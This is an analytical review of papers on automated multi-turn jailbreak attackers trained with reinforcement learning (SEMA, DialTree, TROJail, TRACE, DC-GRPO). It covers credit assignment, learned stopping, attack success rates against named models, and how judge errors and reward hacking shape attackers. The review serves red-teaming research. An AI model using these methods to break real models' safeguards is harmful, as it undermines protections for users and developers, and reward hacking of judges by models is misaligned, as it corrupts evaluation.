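Most closed-loop attackers use a judge to check every reply and stop when it accepts one. This requires many judge calls and can inflate the measured success rate. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of failed replies, and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of ten failed replies about 40% of the time. If the conversation stops there and the same verdict serves as the final result, the failure counts as a success.

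From the second turn on, SEMA-Auto's attacker reads the target's latest reply and decides for itself whether to stop or send another message. When Feng and colleagues trained it with ordinary GRPO, they found what they call decision collapse, in which the attacker makes the same decision whatever the target writes. It either always continues, so every conversation runs to the turn limit, or always stops, which makes it a single-prompt attacker. Both forms appeared in runs that differed only in random seed. The collapse happened within one or two updates, and the attacker never recovered.

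Feng and colleagues trace the problem partly to the untrained model, which is bad at telling success from failure. It stopped after 35.0% of outright refusals and continued after 56.9% of replies that complied but included a disclaimer. Swapping the order of the two options in its instructions changed its stopping rate from 3.9% to 44%. Because most of its decisions were wrong, training discouraged nearly everything it did and soon drove it to one extreme.

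After that, extra rewards couldn't bring it back, because a reward can only reinforce decisions the attacker still sometimes makes. If the attacker always continues and the researchers offer a bonus for stopping after a success, no conversation in the group earns the bonus, so it doesn't affect the advantages.

GRPO also scores conversations against one another, although whether the attacker should stop depends only on the latest reply. Suppose the attacker correctly stops after a success in four conversations, with rewards of 0.90, 0.90, 0.98 and 0.98. The mean is 0.94 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so the first two conversations get an advantage of −1. The update then makes the correct decision to stop less likely in those two conversations.

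In one run, the researchers excluded the decision from the update and trained only on the attack messages. The decision still collapsed, much as DialTree's format markers had.

The remedy is to teach the decision separately. The attacker first learns from conversations labelled with the correct decision at each turn. Reinforcement learning then continues with an added loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DS}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DS}} = -\,\text{average of } \log \pi_\theta(\hat d_t \mid s_t)$$

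$\hat d_t$ is the correct decision, which is to stop if the latest reply scored at least a threshold $\tau$ and to continue otherwise. The probability $\pi_\theta$ covers only these two options, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the added loss. If the attacker should stop but gives stopping a probability of 0.01, the loss for that decision is $-\log 0.01 = 4.6$. The update raises the probability of stopping even if the attacker didn't stop in any of the group's conversations.

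The researchers measured how well the attacker recognized success on a test set split evenly between the two decisions, where a collapsed attacker scores 0.5. The attacker scored 0.597 without the added loss and 0.921 at the highest weight they tried. The attack success rate was also higher at every weight than without the added loss.

The paper also supports part of SEMA's case against reading replies. Feng and colleagues found that replies steering the conversation towards safety distracted the untrained attacker, which then tended to repeat one message almost unchanged. When a reply came close to success, the next reply scored lower 65.7% of the time and higher 23.1%. They therefore prepared the closed-loop attacker by having the model write scripts, playing them out against a target and turning the results into training conversations.

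### How much the replies were worth

The most useful comparison is between SEMA and SEMA-Auto. Both learned from the same number of goals against the same target, Llama-3.1-8B, and the same classifier judged their HarmBench results. SEMA's attacker has 8 billion parameters and SEMA-Auto's has 7 billion. This difference probably didn't favour SEMA-Auto, since its starting model did worse than SEMA's 8-billion-parameter one in SEMA's ablations.

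SEMA-Auto also used a stronger judge for its training reward and a different preparatory stage from SEMA's. At test time it could take up to ten turns, while SEMA always sent seven messages. In an earlier ablation, a stronger reward judge raised SEMA's HarmBench average by 3.6 points, so the judge could account for some of the gap.

The table shows success rates on HarmBench in percent, with one conversation per goal. The "last reply" columns count only conversations that ended in a success, and the "any reply" columns count conversations with a success at any turn.

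| Target | SEMA, last reply | SEMA-Auto, last reply | SEMA, any reply | SEMA-Auto, any reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 73.0 | 77.4 | 92.5 | 88.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.4 | 95.6 | 87.4 | 96.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.5 | 90.6 | 93.1 | 96.9 |
| GPT-4o | 62.9 | 80.5 | 78.0 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.4 | 66.7 | 67.9 | 74.8 |
| Average | 67.4 | 82.2 | 83.8 | 88.8 |

SEMA-Auto leads SEMA by 14.7 points when only the last reply is judged, but by 5.0 points when any reply counts. On about 16% of goals, SEMA's script drew a successful reply but then continued, and the last reply was not a success. Roughly two thirds of SEMA-Auto's lead therefore seems to come from ending the conversation at a better moment rather than from choosing better messages. This estimate is rough because SEMA's longer conversations gave it more chances to succeed in the "any reply" columns.

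A red team with its own judge could get much of this benefit without a closed-loop attacker by checking the target's reply to each scripted message and stopping at the first success. Learned stopping also saves money when nobody checks the replies. On HarmBench, SEMA-Auto sent 3.7 messages per conversation and SEMA sent seven. SEMA-Auto therefore had about 22 successes per 100 target replies, and SEMA had about 10.

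SEMA-Auto's lead was smallest on the training target, where SEMA was ahead when any reply counted. This fits the idea that reading replies helps less when the target is familiar. But when the researchers retrained both attackers against each of four more resistant models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra, SEMA-Auto still led by 12 to 19 points on HarmBench. On AdvBench, which supplied the training goals, its lead was only 1.2 points against GPT-6 Astra and 2.3 against Claude Haiku 4.5. Reading replies may therefore also help with unfamiliar goals, but all these figures count only the last reply, so they include the benefit of stopping.

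The best-matched comparison in the paper is between SEMA-Auto and TRACE, a closed-loop attacker from May 2026. They had the same 7-billion-parameter starting model, training target and ten-turn limit, but TRACE averaged 67.9% on HarmBench, 14.3 points lower than SEMA-Auto. Both attackers read the replies, so the gap must come from other differences in how they were trained. Against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, TRACE scored 30.2%, well below SEMA's scripts. After retraining against GPT-6 Astra, it reached 3.8%, compared with 26.4% for SEMA. An attacker that reads the replies can therefore do worse than one that never sees them, which fits SEMA's argument about the difficulty of training.

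Feng and colleagues also varied the threshold $\tau$ for counting a reply as a success. With a threshold of 0.7, the attacker learned to send an average of 1.02 messages per conversation, so it almost never acted on a reply. With 0.95, it sent 2.47. All five runs ended with validation rewards between 0.919 and 0.937, so by that measure the attacker that usually sent one message did about as well as the one that sent two or three.

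## May to July 2026: which turn earned the result?

The training algorithm has to divide the credit for a conversation among its messages. SEMA and DialTree give every message in a conversation the same advantage, while TROJail adds hand-chosen rewards for single turns. Two groups proposed more general rules in 2026. In May, *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRACE, which removes a turn from a finished conversation and checks whether the attack still works. In July, Park and colleagues introduced DC-GRPO (decomposed credit GRPO), which has the judge score every reply and credits each message only with the scores from its own turn onwards.

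### When every turn receives the total

Suppose a judge scores each reply in two conversations on the same goal:

| Conversation | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Total | From turn 2 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

If these two conversations are the whole group and every turn receives the total, all of A's messages get an advantage of +1 and all of B's get −1. But from the second turn on, B did much better. A's later messages get credit for a score earned before the attacker wrote them.

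Park and colleagues show where this comes from by splitting the ordinary advantage at turn $t$ into two parts:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{k-1}(r_{i,k}-\mu^r_k)}{\sigma^R_1} + \frac{\gamma^{t-1}(R_{i,t}-\mu^R_t)}{\sigma^R_1}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is the score of conversation $i$ at turn $k$, $R_{i,t}$ is its return from turn $t$ to the end, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. The first fraction, the "prefix credit", depends only on earlier turns. For A's second message it is (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.15 = 2.67, while the second fraction is (0.2 − 0.45) / 0.15 = −1.67. They add up to +1, so the prefix credit turns a penalty into a reward. When one conversation scores higher than another on earlier turns but lower on the rest, the total ranks the remaining turns in the wrong order if the earlier lead (0.8 here) exceeds the later deficit (0.5).

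Over many conversations, this does less damage than the example suggests. A's first score is the same whatever the attacker writes next, so on average it doesn't favour one second message over another. Prefix credit mostly adds noise to the updates, and removing it makes them more precise without changing the attacker's objective.

The problem arises when researchers add turn scores to ordinary GRPO but still give every turn the same advantage, so later turns get credit for earlier scores. SEMA and DialTree avoid this because they give only one reward per conversation. TROJail avoids it by counting each turn's process rewards only from that turn on.

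### Immediate and future credit

The return from turn $t$ consists of the current score and the discounted return from the next turn, $R_{i,t} = r_{i,t} + \gamma R_{i,t+1}$. The group averages follow the same rule, so subtracting them gives

$$R_{i,t}-\mu^R_t = (r_{i,t}-\mu^r_t) + \gamma\,(R_{i,t+1}-\mu^R_{t+1})$$

The left side measures how much better conversation $i$ did from turn $t$ on than the group did. On the right, the first term concerns the reply to the current message and the second concerns everything later. DC-GRPO divides each term by its own standard deviation, which gives an immediate credit $I$ and a future credit $F$, and then adds them with weights:

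$$I_{i,t}=\frac{r_{i,t}-\mu^r_t}{\sigma^r_t},\qquad F_{i,t}=\frac{R_{i,t+1}-\mu^R_{t+1}}{\sigma^R_{t+1}},\qquad \hat{A}_{i,t}=w^I_t\,I_{i,t}+w^F_t\,F_{i,t}$$

At the last turn there is no future credit, and in a one-turn conversation the method is the same as GRPO.

Park and colleagues tried two sets of weights. Static weighting fixes them at 1 and $\alpha$, and the researcher chooses $\alpha$ to set how much the future counts. Dynamic weighting standardizes the whole remaining return, $(R_{i,t}-\mu^R_t)/\sigma^R_t$. This is equivalent to weights of $\sigma^r_t/\sigma^R_t$ and $\gamma\sigma^R_{t+1}/\sigma^R_t$, so the part that varies more within the group counts for more.

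For conversation A, with $\gamma = 1$, the rules give these advantages (B's have the opposite sign):

| Rule | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total to every turn | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Dynamic weighting | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Static weighting, $\alpha = 1$ | 0 | −2 | −1 |

Both versions discourage A's later messages, but they treat its opening message differently. That message drew a better reply than B's but led to a worse continuation. Static weighting standardizes these two differences to +1 and −1, so they cancel. Dynamic weighting keeps their sizes, so it encourages the opening because the immediate lead of 0.8 outweighs the later deficit of 0.5.

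With static weighting, as with GRPO, a tiny difference that may be only judge noise can count as much as a large one. Dynamic weighting avoids this, but large variation in later turns can outweigh a small, real difference in the current one. The choice made little difference in practice. Dynamic weighting averaged 98.26% and static weighting 97.88% in the main results, and when Park and colleagues trained against a more resistant target, which one did better depended on the learning-rate schedule.

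Neither version compares messages that share a history, as DialTree's branches do, so B's higher remaining return at turn 2 may be due to its opening rather than its second message. A critic could also help separate these effects. *VETTA* (2026), a method for training agents, learns separate value estimates for turns and tokens, then combines the resulting advantages. Its experiments cover four agent benchmarks, and intermediate progress is harder to score in jailbreaking than in many agent tasks.

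### What DC-GRPO maximizes

If the judge scores only the last reply and there is no discount, the remaining return at every turn is that one score. Every message in the conversation then gets the same advantage, so dynamic DC-GRPO is the same as ordinary GRPO. Adding a discount doesn't change this in Park and colleagues' experiments, because all their conversations have the same number of turns. The discount therefore multiplies every return at a given turn by the same factor, which cancels in the standardization.

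DC-GRPO therefore can't identify which turn led to a final result. It needs a judge score for each turn and trains the attacker to maximize the sum of those scores.

As with TROJail's harm reward, a failed attack can earn more than a successful one. If success requires a score of 0.9, five replies scoring 0.7 each earn 3.5, while four replies scoring 0.1 each followed by one scoring 1 earn 1.4. The sum also favours attackers that succeed early and keep the target answering. Five fully harmful replies earn 5, while a single one at the end earns 1.

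The results fit this incentive. Among attacks that HarmBench's classifier labeled successful, DC-GRPO's first success came at turn 1.67 on average, and SEMA's, whose reward depends only on the last reply, came at turn 3.06. When only the last reply of a single conversation counted, success rates on the training target were 71.4% for DC-GRPO and 71.1% for SEMA. When each goal got three attempts and a success at any turn counted, DC-GRPO led on that target by 97.8% to 93.4%, so the more lenient measure may explain part of that lead.

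### Does future credit help?

Setting $\alpha$ to zero removes future credit, so the attacker is trained only on the reply to each message. This directly tests whether ignoring later turns weakens the attacker, a comparison missing from TROJail's ablation. With three attempts per goal, the attacker trained without future credit averaged a 90.6% success rate against Llama-3.1-8B, the training target, compared with 97.3% when immediate and future credit had equal weight. The gap was much larger against Gemma-2-9B, at 72.6% compared with 95.3%.

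Ignoring later turns therefore makes the attacker less successful, but even the attacker that did so achieved nine goals in ten against the training target. Against gpt-oss-20B, the most resistant model in this test, it did better than the attacker with equal weights (28.8% compared with 21.5%). Giving a turn credit for later results seems to help against most of these targets, though not all.

Park and colleagues also trained an attacker that gives every turn the standardized score of the last reply. With three attempts, it did about as well as DC-GRPO, and on the training target it was slightly ahead of the dynamic version (97.2% compared with 96.8%). The differences are clearer with one attempt. This table shows the average success rate over the three sets of goals, in percent:

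| Credit rule | Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last reply's score to every turn | 84.1 | 92.3 | 67.6 | 92.8 |
| DC-GRPO, static | 87.4 | 93.9 | 75.3 | 93.3 |
| DC-GRPO, dynamic | 87.8 | 92.9 | 81.7 | 91.3 |

The dynamic version gains 3.8 points on the training target, 14.1 on Gemma and almost nothing on Qwen, and loses 1.5 on Mistral. TROJail's process rewards also helped most against Gemma, so scoring individual turns may be especially useful against that model.

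The two attackers differ both in which turns are rewarded and in how credit is divided among them. The measure counts a success at any of the five turns. DC-GRPO's reward also covers all five, but the other attacker gets no reward for harmful replies before the last turn. Some of the gain may therefore come from a reward that better matches the measure, rather than from a better division of credit. Training an attacker on the sum of all turn scores, with that sum given to every turn, would separate the two effects. Park and colleagues criticize this rule in their derivation, but their ablations don't include it.

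### Removing a turn

TRACE, by He and colleagues, goes back to a reward based on the final reply and tries to work out which turns earned it. After a conversation ends, TRACE removes one of the attacker's earlier messages and the target's reply to it, leaving a note that a round is missing. It keeps the attacker's final message the same and has the target answer it again. It repeats this for each earlier turn.

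They first used this leave-one-turn-out test to sort turns into four kinds:

| Original conversation | Attack fails without the turn | Attack succeeds without the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | Critical: 47.1% | Redundant: 52.9% |
| Failed | Neutral: 94.1% | Obstructive: 5.9% |

He and colleagues call the last kind "safety-critical", because the turn was keeping the target safe. By their count, nearly half of the earlier turns in successful conversations were critical, so their conclusion that only a few turns drive success seems too strong. The count better supports the claim that ordinary GRPO often rewards messages the attack didn't need.

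For training, TRACE uses the size of the change. The raw credit of turn $t$ is the drop in the final score when that turn is missing:

$$c_t = r(x_0, y_T) - r(x_0, y'_T)$$

where $y_T$ is the original final reply and $y'_T$ is the new one. TRACE standardizes these credits within the conversation to get $z_t$, limits extreme values, and turns them into multipliers for the outcome advantage:

$$m_t = (1-\lambda) + \lambda\,(T-1)\,\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{s<T} e^{z_s}}$$

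The constant $\lambda$ sets how far the credit may depart from equal shares. The final message always has a multiplier of 1, because the test never removes it.

Suppose a four-turn attack scores 0.9, and that removing only the first turn gives 0.1, only the second 0.9, and only the third 0.5. The raw credits for these turns are then 0.8, 0 and 0.4. With $\lambda = 0.5$, their multipliers are about 1.59, 0.59 and 0.82, and the last turn's multiplier is 1. The four multipliers average 1, so the method redistributes credit without changing the average. The useless second turn keeps more than half of its original credit, so the attacker still learns to repeat it, but less strongly.

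### How far the removal test can be trusted

Assigning credit by removing one turn at a time fails when turns can replace each other. Suppose either of two early turns is enough for the attack to succeed. Removing one leaves the other, so both look redundant, even though the attack would fail if both were removed. If a third turn adds 0.05 to the final score, it gets the highest raw credit in the conversation. With $\lambda = 0.5$, that nearly irrelevant turn gets a multiplier of 1.71, while the two early turns get 0.65 each.

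The standardization also causes a problem in short conversations. A three-turn conversation has only two earlier turns to compare, and their standardized credits are always +1 and −1 unless they tie. Raw credits of 0.8 and 0 therefore produce the same multipliers as raw credits of 0.02 and 0.01. TRACE's training conversations averaged about three turns, so this case must come up often.

A single new reply can also mislead. For example, if a final message succeeds 60% of the time with or without an earlier turn, the new reply will fail 40% of the time after a successful original attack, making the irrelevant turn look critical. If another final message succeeds only 5% of the time, 95% of irrelevant turns in failed conversations will look neutral. These made-up rates are close to the observed 47.1% and 94.1%, even though no turn has an effect in either example.

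Chance probably isn't the main explanation for the figures, because He and colleagues set the target to always choose the most probable next token, which removes most of the randomness. But a small change in the history can still change a borderline reply. The note about a missing round is itself such a change, and adding the note without removing a round would show how often it alters the result. The attacker also wrote the final message for the full conversation, so that message may refer to something the target can no longer see. He and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and describe their test as an approximation that recovers neither exact causal effects nor Shapley values.

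### Shapley values

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a standard way to divide a joint result among contributors. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) explains that it is the only division with a certain set of properties. Equal contributors get equal credit, irrelevant ones get nothing, and the credits add up to the total.

To apply it to a conversation, let $N$ be the $n$ turns before the last, and let $v(S)$ be the final score when the history contains only the turns in a subset $S$. The credit of turn $t$ is

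$$\phi_t = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{t\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{t\})-v(S)\big]$$

This is the average amount that turn $t$ adds if we build up the history one turn at a time, in every possible order. Three made-up cases with two early turns show how it differs from the removal test, assuming the attack scores 1 when it works and 0 otherwise:

| Case | Removal test | Shapley values |
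|---|---|---|
| Either turn is enough | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Both turns are necessary | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Only the first turn matters | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

Shapley values solve the problem of interchangeable turns, and they don't count the same success twice when both turns are necessary. But the removal test can tell these two cases apart, while Shapley values give the same credits in both. That distinction can help a red team that wants to know which single turn a defence should block.

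Exact Shapley values require a score for each of the $2^n$ subsets of the $n$ earlier turns. The original conversation supplies one of these scores, so the target must generate $2^n - 1$ new replies. A five-turn conversation needs 15, compared with four for the removal test, and a ten-turn conversation needs 511, compared with nine. Sampling some of the possible orders would reduce the number but add noise. Many of the subsets also leave out most of the conversation, so the target would be answering the final message with hardly any of its context.

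Other researchers have used Shapley values where the parts are easier to separate. *SCAR* (2025) divides the reward for a single text among its tokens or longer spans, and the shares add up to the full reward. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses Shapley values to credit cooperating agents, alongside a shared reward and one for using tools well. A system with three agents has only eight subsets.

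TRACE's own test adds few target replies, partly because it skips failed conversations and conversations with fewer than three turns. During training against gpt-oss-20B, He and colleagues counted an average of 3.16 target replies per conversation for TRACE, compared with 3.08 for ordinary GRPO.

### Dividing the blame after a failure

The removal test is not very informative for failed conversations, because almost every turn in them looks neutral. TRACE instead compares each message in a failed conversation with those at the same point in successful conversations against the same target. A message gets more of the blame if its apparent harmfulness was unusual for that point or if it strayed too far from the goal. Suppose three turns have deviation scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. If half the blame is divided equally and half in proportion to these scores, the multipliers are 1.5, 0.83 and 0.67.

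He and colleagues build a separate profile for each target because targets react differently. Against gpt-oss-20B, attacks that met a refusal in the first two turns rarely succeeded, while attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could still recover. The profiles come from an earlier attacker trained with ordinary GRPO, so they reflect that attacker's habits. An unfamiliar approach that fails once is penalized more because it differs from those habits, even if a slightly better version would have worked.

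The equations can also discourage the turn that gets the most credit, or encourage the one that gets the most blame. TRACE chooses its multipliers by whether the attack succeeded, but the outcome advantage depends on how the conversation compares with its group. If four successful attacks score 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.91, the last has an advantage of −1.73. Its most critical turn has the largest multiplier, so the update discourages that turn most. In a group where every attack fails, the highest-scoring attack has a positive advantage, so the update most encourages the turn with the most blame.

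### What each part of TRACE adds

TRACE also applies a small penalty to any message that the target refuses. He and colleagues added the parts one after another and trained a separate attacker against each target. The table shows average success rates over three sets of goals, in percent, with one attempt of up to five turns:

| Attacker | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-20B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
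| Before reinforcement learning | 43.0 | 23.2 | 20.8 | 29.0 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 80.2 | 71.9 | 65.1 | 72.4 |
| With credit after success | 86.2 | 73.6 | 72.6 | 77.4 |
| With blame after failure as well | 87.8 | 79.8 | 77.2 | 81.6 |
| With refusal penalty as well | 90.9 | 82.6 | 81.3 | 85.0 |

Ordinary GRPO accounts for 43.4 of the 56 points gained. The three additions account for the other 12.6, and each one raises the average on all three targets. That consistency matters because some of the individual gains are small enough to be due to variation between training runs, which the paper's confidence intervals don't include. The refusal penalty helps only against the training target and makes the attacker worse against others.

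The removal test adds 5.1 points on average, but only 1.7 on Llama. He and colleagues treat the improvement as indirect evidence that the test finds useful turns. They also note that conversations became slightly shorter, falling from 2.77 to 2.65 turns on average, so longer conversations don't explain the improvement. A stricter check would randomly shuffle the multipliers among the earlier turns. If the attacker still improved, the benefit would have to come from something other than identifying the right turns. He and colleagues also converted the critical turns into training data for defending the target.

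### Comparing the headline results

TRACE's headline result is a relative improvement of about 25% over TROJail (87.1% versus 70.0%, a difference of 17.1 percentage points). The 87.1% comes from an attacker trained on two targets at once. Attackers trained on a single target averaged 85.0%, a relative improvement of 21% over TROJail.

He and colleagues call TROJail the strongest baseline that uses reinforcement learning, but ordinary GRPO scored higher in their ablation, at 72.4%. The single-target attackers improved on that by 17%. TROJail's result is low even though Xiong and colleagues found that adding process rewards to an outcome reward gained 4.8 points. The two studies used different targets and training code, so the low result doesn't show that the process rewards were harmful.

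The headline comparison for DC-GRPO is 98.26% against 86.23% for TROJail, with three attempts per goal. Park and colleagues copied the TROJail average from Xiong and colleagues' paper and reran only one baseline, SEMA. The copied number seems sound as a measure of TROJail, because He and colleagues got similar results to the published ones when they reran it on HarmBench goals. It reached 83.7% against Llama (published as 84.5%) and 91.8% against Qwen (published as 92.0%).

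The choice of attacker model is a bigger problem. DC-GRPO's headline attacker started from Qwen3-4B, a newer and larger model than the Qwen2.5-3B used in both reruns. When Park and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B, their attacker averaged 89.1% with dynamic weighting and 92.9% with static weighting on the same targets and goals. That reduces the lead over TROJail's published average from about 12 points to 2.9 and 6.7 points, respectively. Most of the dynamic version's headline lead therefore comes from the starting model rather than from how credit is divided.

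A closer comparison is possible for HarmBench goals against Llama-3.1-8B, where both papers report ASR@3 for attackers that started from Qwen2.5-3B and had up to five turns:

| Attacker | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| TROJail, rerun by He and colleagues | 83.7 |
| SEMA, rerun by Park and colleagues | 88.5 |
| DC-GRPO, dynamic | 89.5 |
| DC-GRPO, static | 92.5 |
| TRACE | 92.5 |

TRACE and static DC-GRPO perform about equally well, although TRACE infers each turn's credit from the final reply and static DC-GRPO has a judge score every reply. The comparison is approximate because He and colleagues tested on only 159 of the 200 goals. TRACE also had an advantage because HarmBench's classifier both supplied its training reward and judged the test, while DC-GRPO trained with a different judge.

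## The judge as reward: what the attacker is paid for

TRACE and DC-GRPO divide credit differently, but both start from a judge's scores. If the judge is wrong about a reply, dividing credit more finely only assigns the error to particular turns. Slingshot largely avoids this problem because a program can check whether a tool call happened. It is harder to check automatically whether a text is harmful, detailed and relevant to a goal, so most attackers learn from another model's judgments.

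### From verdict to reward

DialTree uses a threshold to turn the judge's verdict into a reward. HarmAug-Guard, a small safety classifier, estimates the probability that each reply is harmful, and the reward is 1 if any reply in the conversation scores above 0.5. The reward therefore doesn't distinguish a score of 0.51 from 0.99, or a near miss from a flat refusal. A higher threshold would remove some false alarms but miss more real successes. Because one reply above the threshold is enough, the classifier also has several chances per conversation to raise a false alarm.

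TROJail and TRACE use a graded score, so near misses still receive some reward. In TRACE, the score comes from the probability that HarmBench's classifier assigns to "yes" when asked whether the reply fulfils the goal. This probability measures the classifier's confidence, not how much harm the reply could do. A mild but unmistakable violation might score 0.99, while a dangerous answer in an unusual form might score 0.6. The attacker therefore learns to elicit replies that the classifier can easily recognize as fulfilling the goal.

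A third option is to combine several criteria, as SEMA does with relevance, harm and detail. This covers more of what researchers care about, but each criterion adds its own errors. Suppose a reply must pass three checks, each of which wrongly passes 10% of bad replies and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. If the errors are independent, only 0.1% of replies that should fail every check get through, but 27% of good replies are rejected. If one model does all three checks, its errors will probably coincide, so more bad replies will get through.

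TROJail's harm reward also depends on whether the target refused, which Xiong and colleagues determine by asking the target to classify its own reply. If the target fails to recognize an evasive answer as a refusal, the error has little effect on the reward, because the answer's harm score is probably close to zero anyway. It matters more if the target labels a harmful answer that includes a disclaimer as a refusal, because the attacker then loses a process reward it should have received.

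Judges also differ in what they look for. HarmBench's classifier compares the reply with the goal, and its instructions, which Park and colleagues reproduce, exclude vague or very short answers and text that merely discusses the behaviour. Safety guards such as Llama Guard were built to detect harmful content of any kind. Xiong and colleagues compared several judges with GPT-4o on 100 replies from each of three sets of goals. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The table shows how often each judge agreed with it, in percent:

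| Judge | AdvBench | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, threshold 0.9 | 82 | 95 | 82 |
| StrongREJECT judge, threshold 0.9 | 75 | 65 | 79 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68 | 78 | 62 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | 54 | 70 | 61 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose setting | 65 | 60 | 53 |

Xiong and colleagues suggest that the two guards agree with GPT-4o less often because they don't check whether a reply is relevant to the goal. An attacker trained on such a guard can earn rewards for harmful text about something else. The percentages overstate how well the judges agree, because two judges agree fairly often by chance. If each labels 80% of replies as successes at random, they will agree 68% of the time. GPT-4o also makes errors, so the table measures agreement with GPT-4o rather than accuracy.

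### When success is rare

A judge that seems accurate can still produce mostly false rewards. Suppose 2% of replies are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Of 10,000 replies, 200 are harmful, and the judge rewards 180 of these. It also rewards 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones, so 73% of the 670 positive rewards are false.

In general, if a share $p$ of replies is truly harmful, the judge catches a share $c$ of them and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, then

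$$\text{false share of positive rewards} = \frac{f\,(1-p)}{c\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

With the same judge, the false share falls quickly as the attacker improves:

| Truly harmful replies | False share of positive rewards |
|---|---|
| 2% | 73% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 30% | 11% |
| 60% | 4% |

The problem is therefore worst at the start of training and on the hardest goals and targets. A starting rate of 2% is realistic for a resistant target. After imitation training and before reinforcement learning, DialTree's attacker succeeded on 51.0% of HarmBench goals against Llama-3.1-8B, but only 3.0% against gpt-oss-20B and 1.5% against Claude 4 Sonnet. These rates are for whole conversations, so the rates per reply were probably lower.

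The tests Guo and colleagues ran to choose their training judge show the same effect in real data. On JailbreakBench, HarmAug-Guard wrongly flagged 27.0% of harmless inputs, yet 78.4% of the inputs it flagged were harmful. On ToxicChat, it wrongly flagged only 7.2% of harmless inputs, but just 46.7% of the inputs it flagged were harmful. Judging by these figures, about half of the JailbreakBench inputs were harmful, compared with about 7% of those from ToxicChat. Because harmful inputs were so much rarer in ToxicChat, a larger share of the flags there were false alarms, despite the lower error rate.

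Guo and colleagues chose HarmAug-Guard because it was fast and caught many harmful requests, including 84.7% of HarmBench's. For an attacker that rarely succeeds, avoiding false alarms may be more important than catching more of the successes. On ToxicChat, another guard they tested, ShieldGemma, caught 56.3% of harmful requests, compared with 81.4% for HarmAug-Guard, but wrongly flagged only 1.5% of harmless ones. If these rates held for an attacker with a 2% success rate, 57% of ShieldGemma's positive rewards would be false, compared with 81% of HarmAug-Guard's, but ShieldGemma would also miss almost half of the real successes. The rates may not carry over, because Guo and colleagues measured them on requests, while the reward depends on the target's replies.

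GRPO amplifies the judge's rare false positives, because an attempt that receives the only reward in its group gets a large advantage. If the judge misses the only success in a group, the attacker learns nothing from that group.

### How training amplifies a judge's mistakes

How false rewards affect the attacker depends on whether the judge's mistakes follow a pattern. In a simplified version of training, the attacker produces each kind of reply in proportion to the rewards that kind earned in the previous round. The judge is the one from the example above, and 2% of the replies are harmful at the start.

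In the first case, the judge's mistakes are random, so every harmless reply has a 5% chance of a reward. In the second, the judge always flags one style of harmless reply, which makes up 5% of the harmless replies at the start, and never flags the others. The table shows the share of truly harmful replies:

| Round | Random mistakes | Mistakes on one style |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
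| 2 | 87% | 25% |
| 3 | 99% | 23% |

Random mistakes by the judge slow the attacker down only briefly, because a harmless reply that earned a reward by luck will probably not earn one again. But if the judge consistently mistakes one style of harmless reply for a success, that style keeps earning reward. By the third round, the judge would score about 98% of replies as successes, although only 23% would be harmful. The attacker even moves slowly away from real successes, because the judge rewards only 90% of them but rewards every reply in the harmless style. GRPO changes the attacker more gradually, but it also reinforces whatever earns the higher average reward.

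An error rate measured before training can therefore be misleading. Both judges in this example wrongly flag 5% of harmless replies at the start. After one round, the second judge flags all of them, because the attacker now elicits only the style of harmless reply that this judge gets wrong. Researchers would have to measure the error rate again on the trained attacker's conversations.

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a higher reward without doing more of what the reward was meant to measure. SEMA's ablations measured one case, in which an attacker rewarded for avoiding refusals learned to ask only harmless questions. The flaw was in the choice of reward, and it could have appeared even if the refusal check made no mistakes. Exploiting a judge's mistakes is harder to detect, because that judge scores the false successes as real ones.

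One way to look for it is to compare the training judge with judges not used in training. Park and colleagues retrained SEMA with Qwen3Guard as the judge and then recorded the turn at which each successful attack first succeeded. The average was turn 1.56 when judged by Qwen3Guard, 2.38 by WildGuard, another safety classifier, and 3.06 by HarmBench's classifier. On average, the training judge accepted replies about a turn and a half earlier than HarmBench's classifier.

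We would expect that if the attacker had learned to exploit Qwen3Guard, but also if Qwen3Guard ignores whether a harmful reply is relevant. Each average covers only the attacks its judge labeled successful, so the three averages describe different sets of conversations. DC-GRPO's attacker also trained on Qwen3Guard, but the gap was much smaller, at 1.43 compared with 1.67.

DC-GRPO's success rates show that training on a questionable judge can still produce real jailbreaks. Qwen3Guard's verdicts matched GPT-4o's least often in most of Xiong and colleagues' comparisons, yet the attacker trained on it succeeded on 99.5% of HarmBench goals against Llama-3.1-8B, according to HarmBench's classifier. That rate is partly due to a lenient measure, which counts a goal as achieved if any of up to fifteen replies is judged a success. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of failed replies, independently,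 it would count a set of fifteen failures as a success 14% of the time. The stricter figure of 73.2%, for the last reply of a single conversation, is better evidence that the attacker learned more than how to exploit Qwen3Guard's mistakes.

### Separate judges for training and testing

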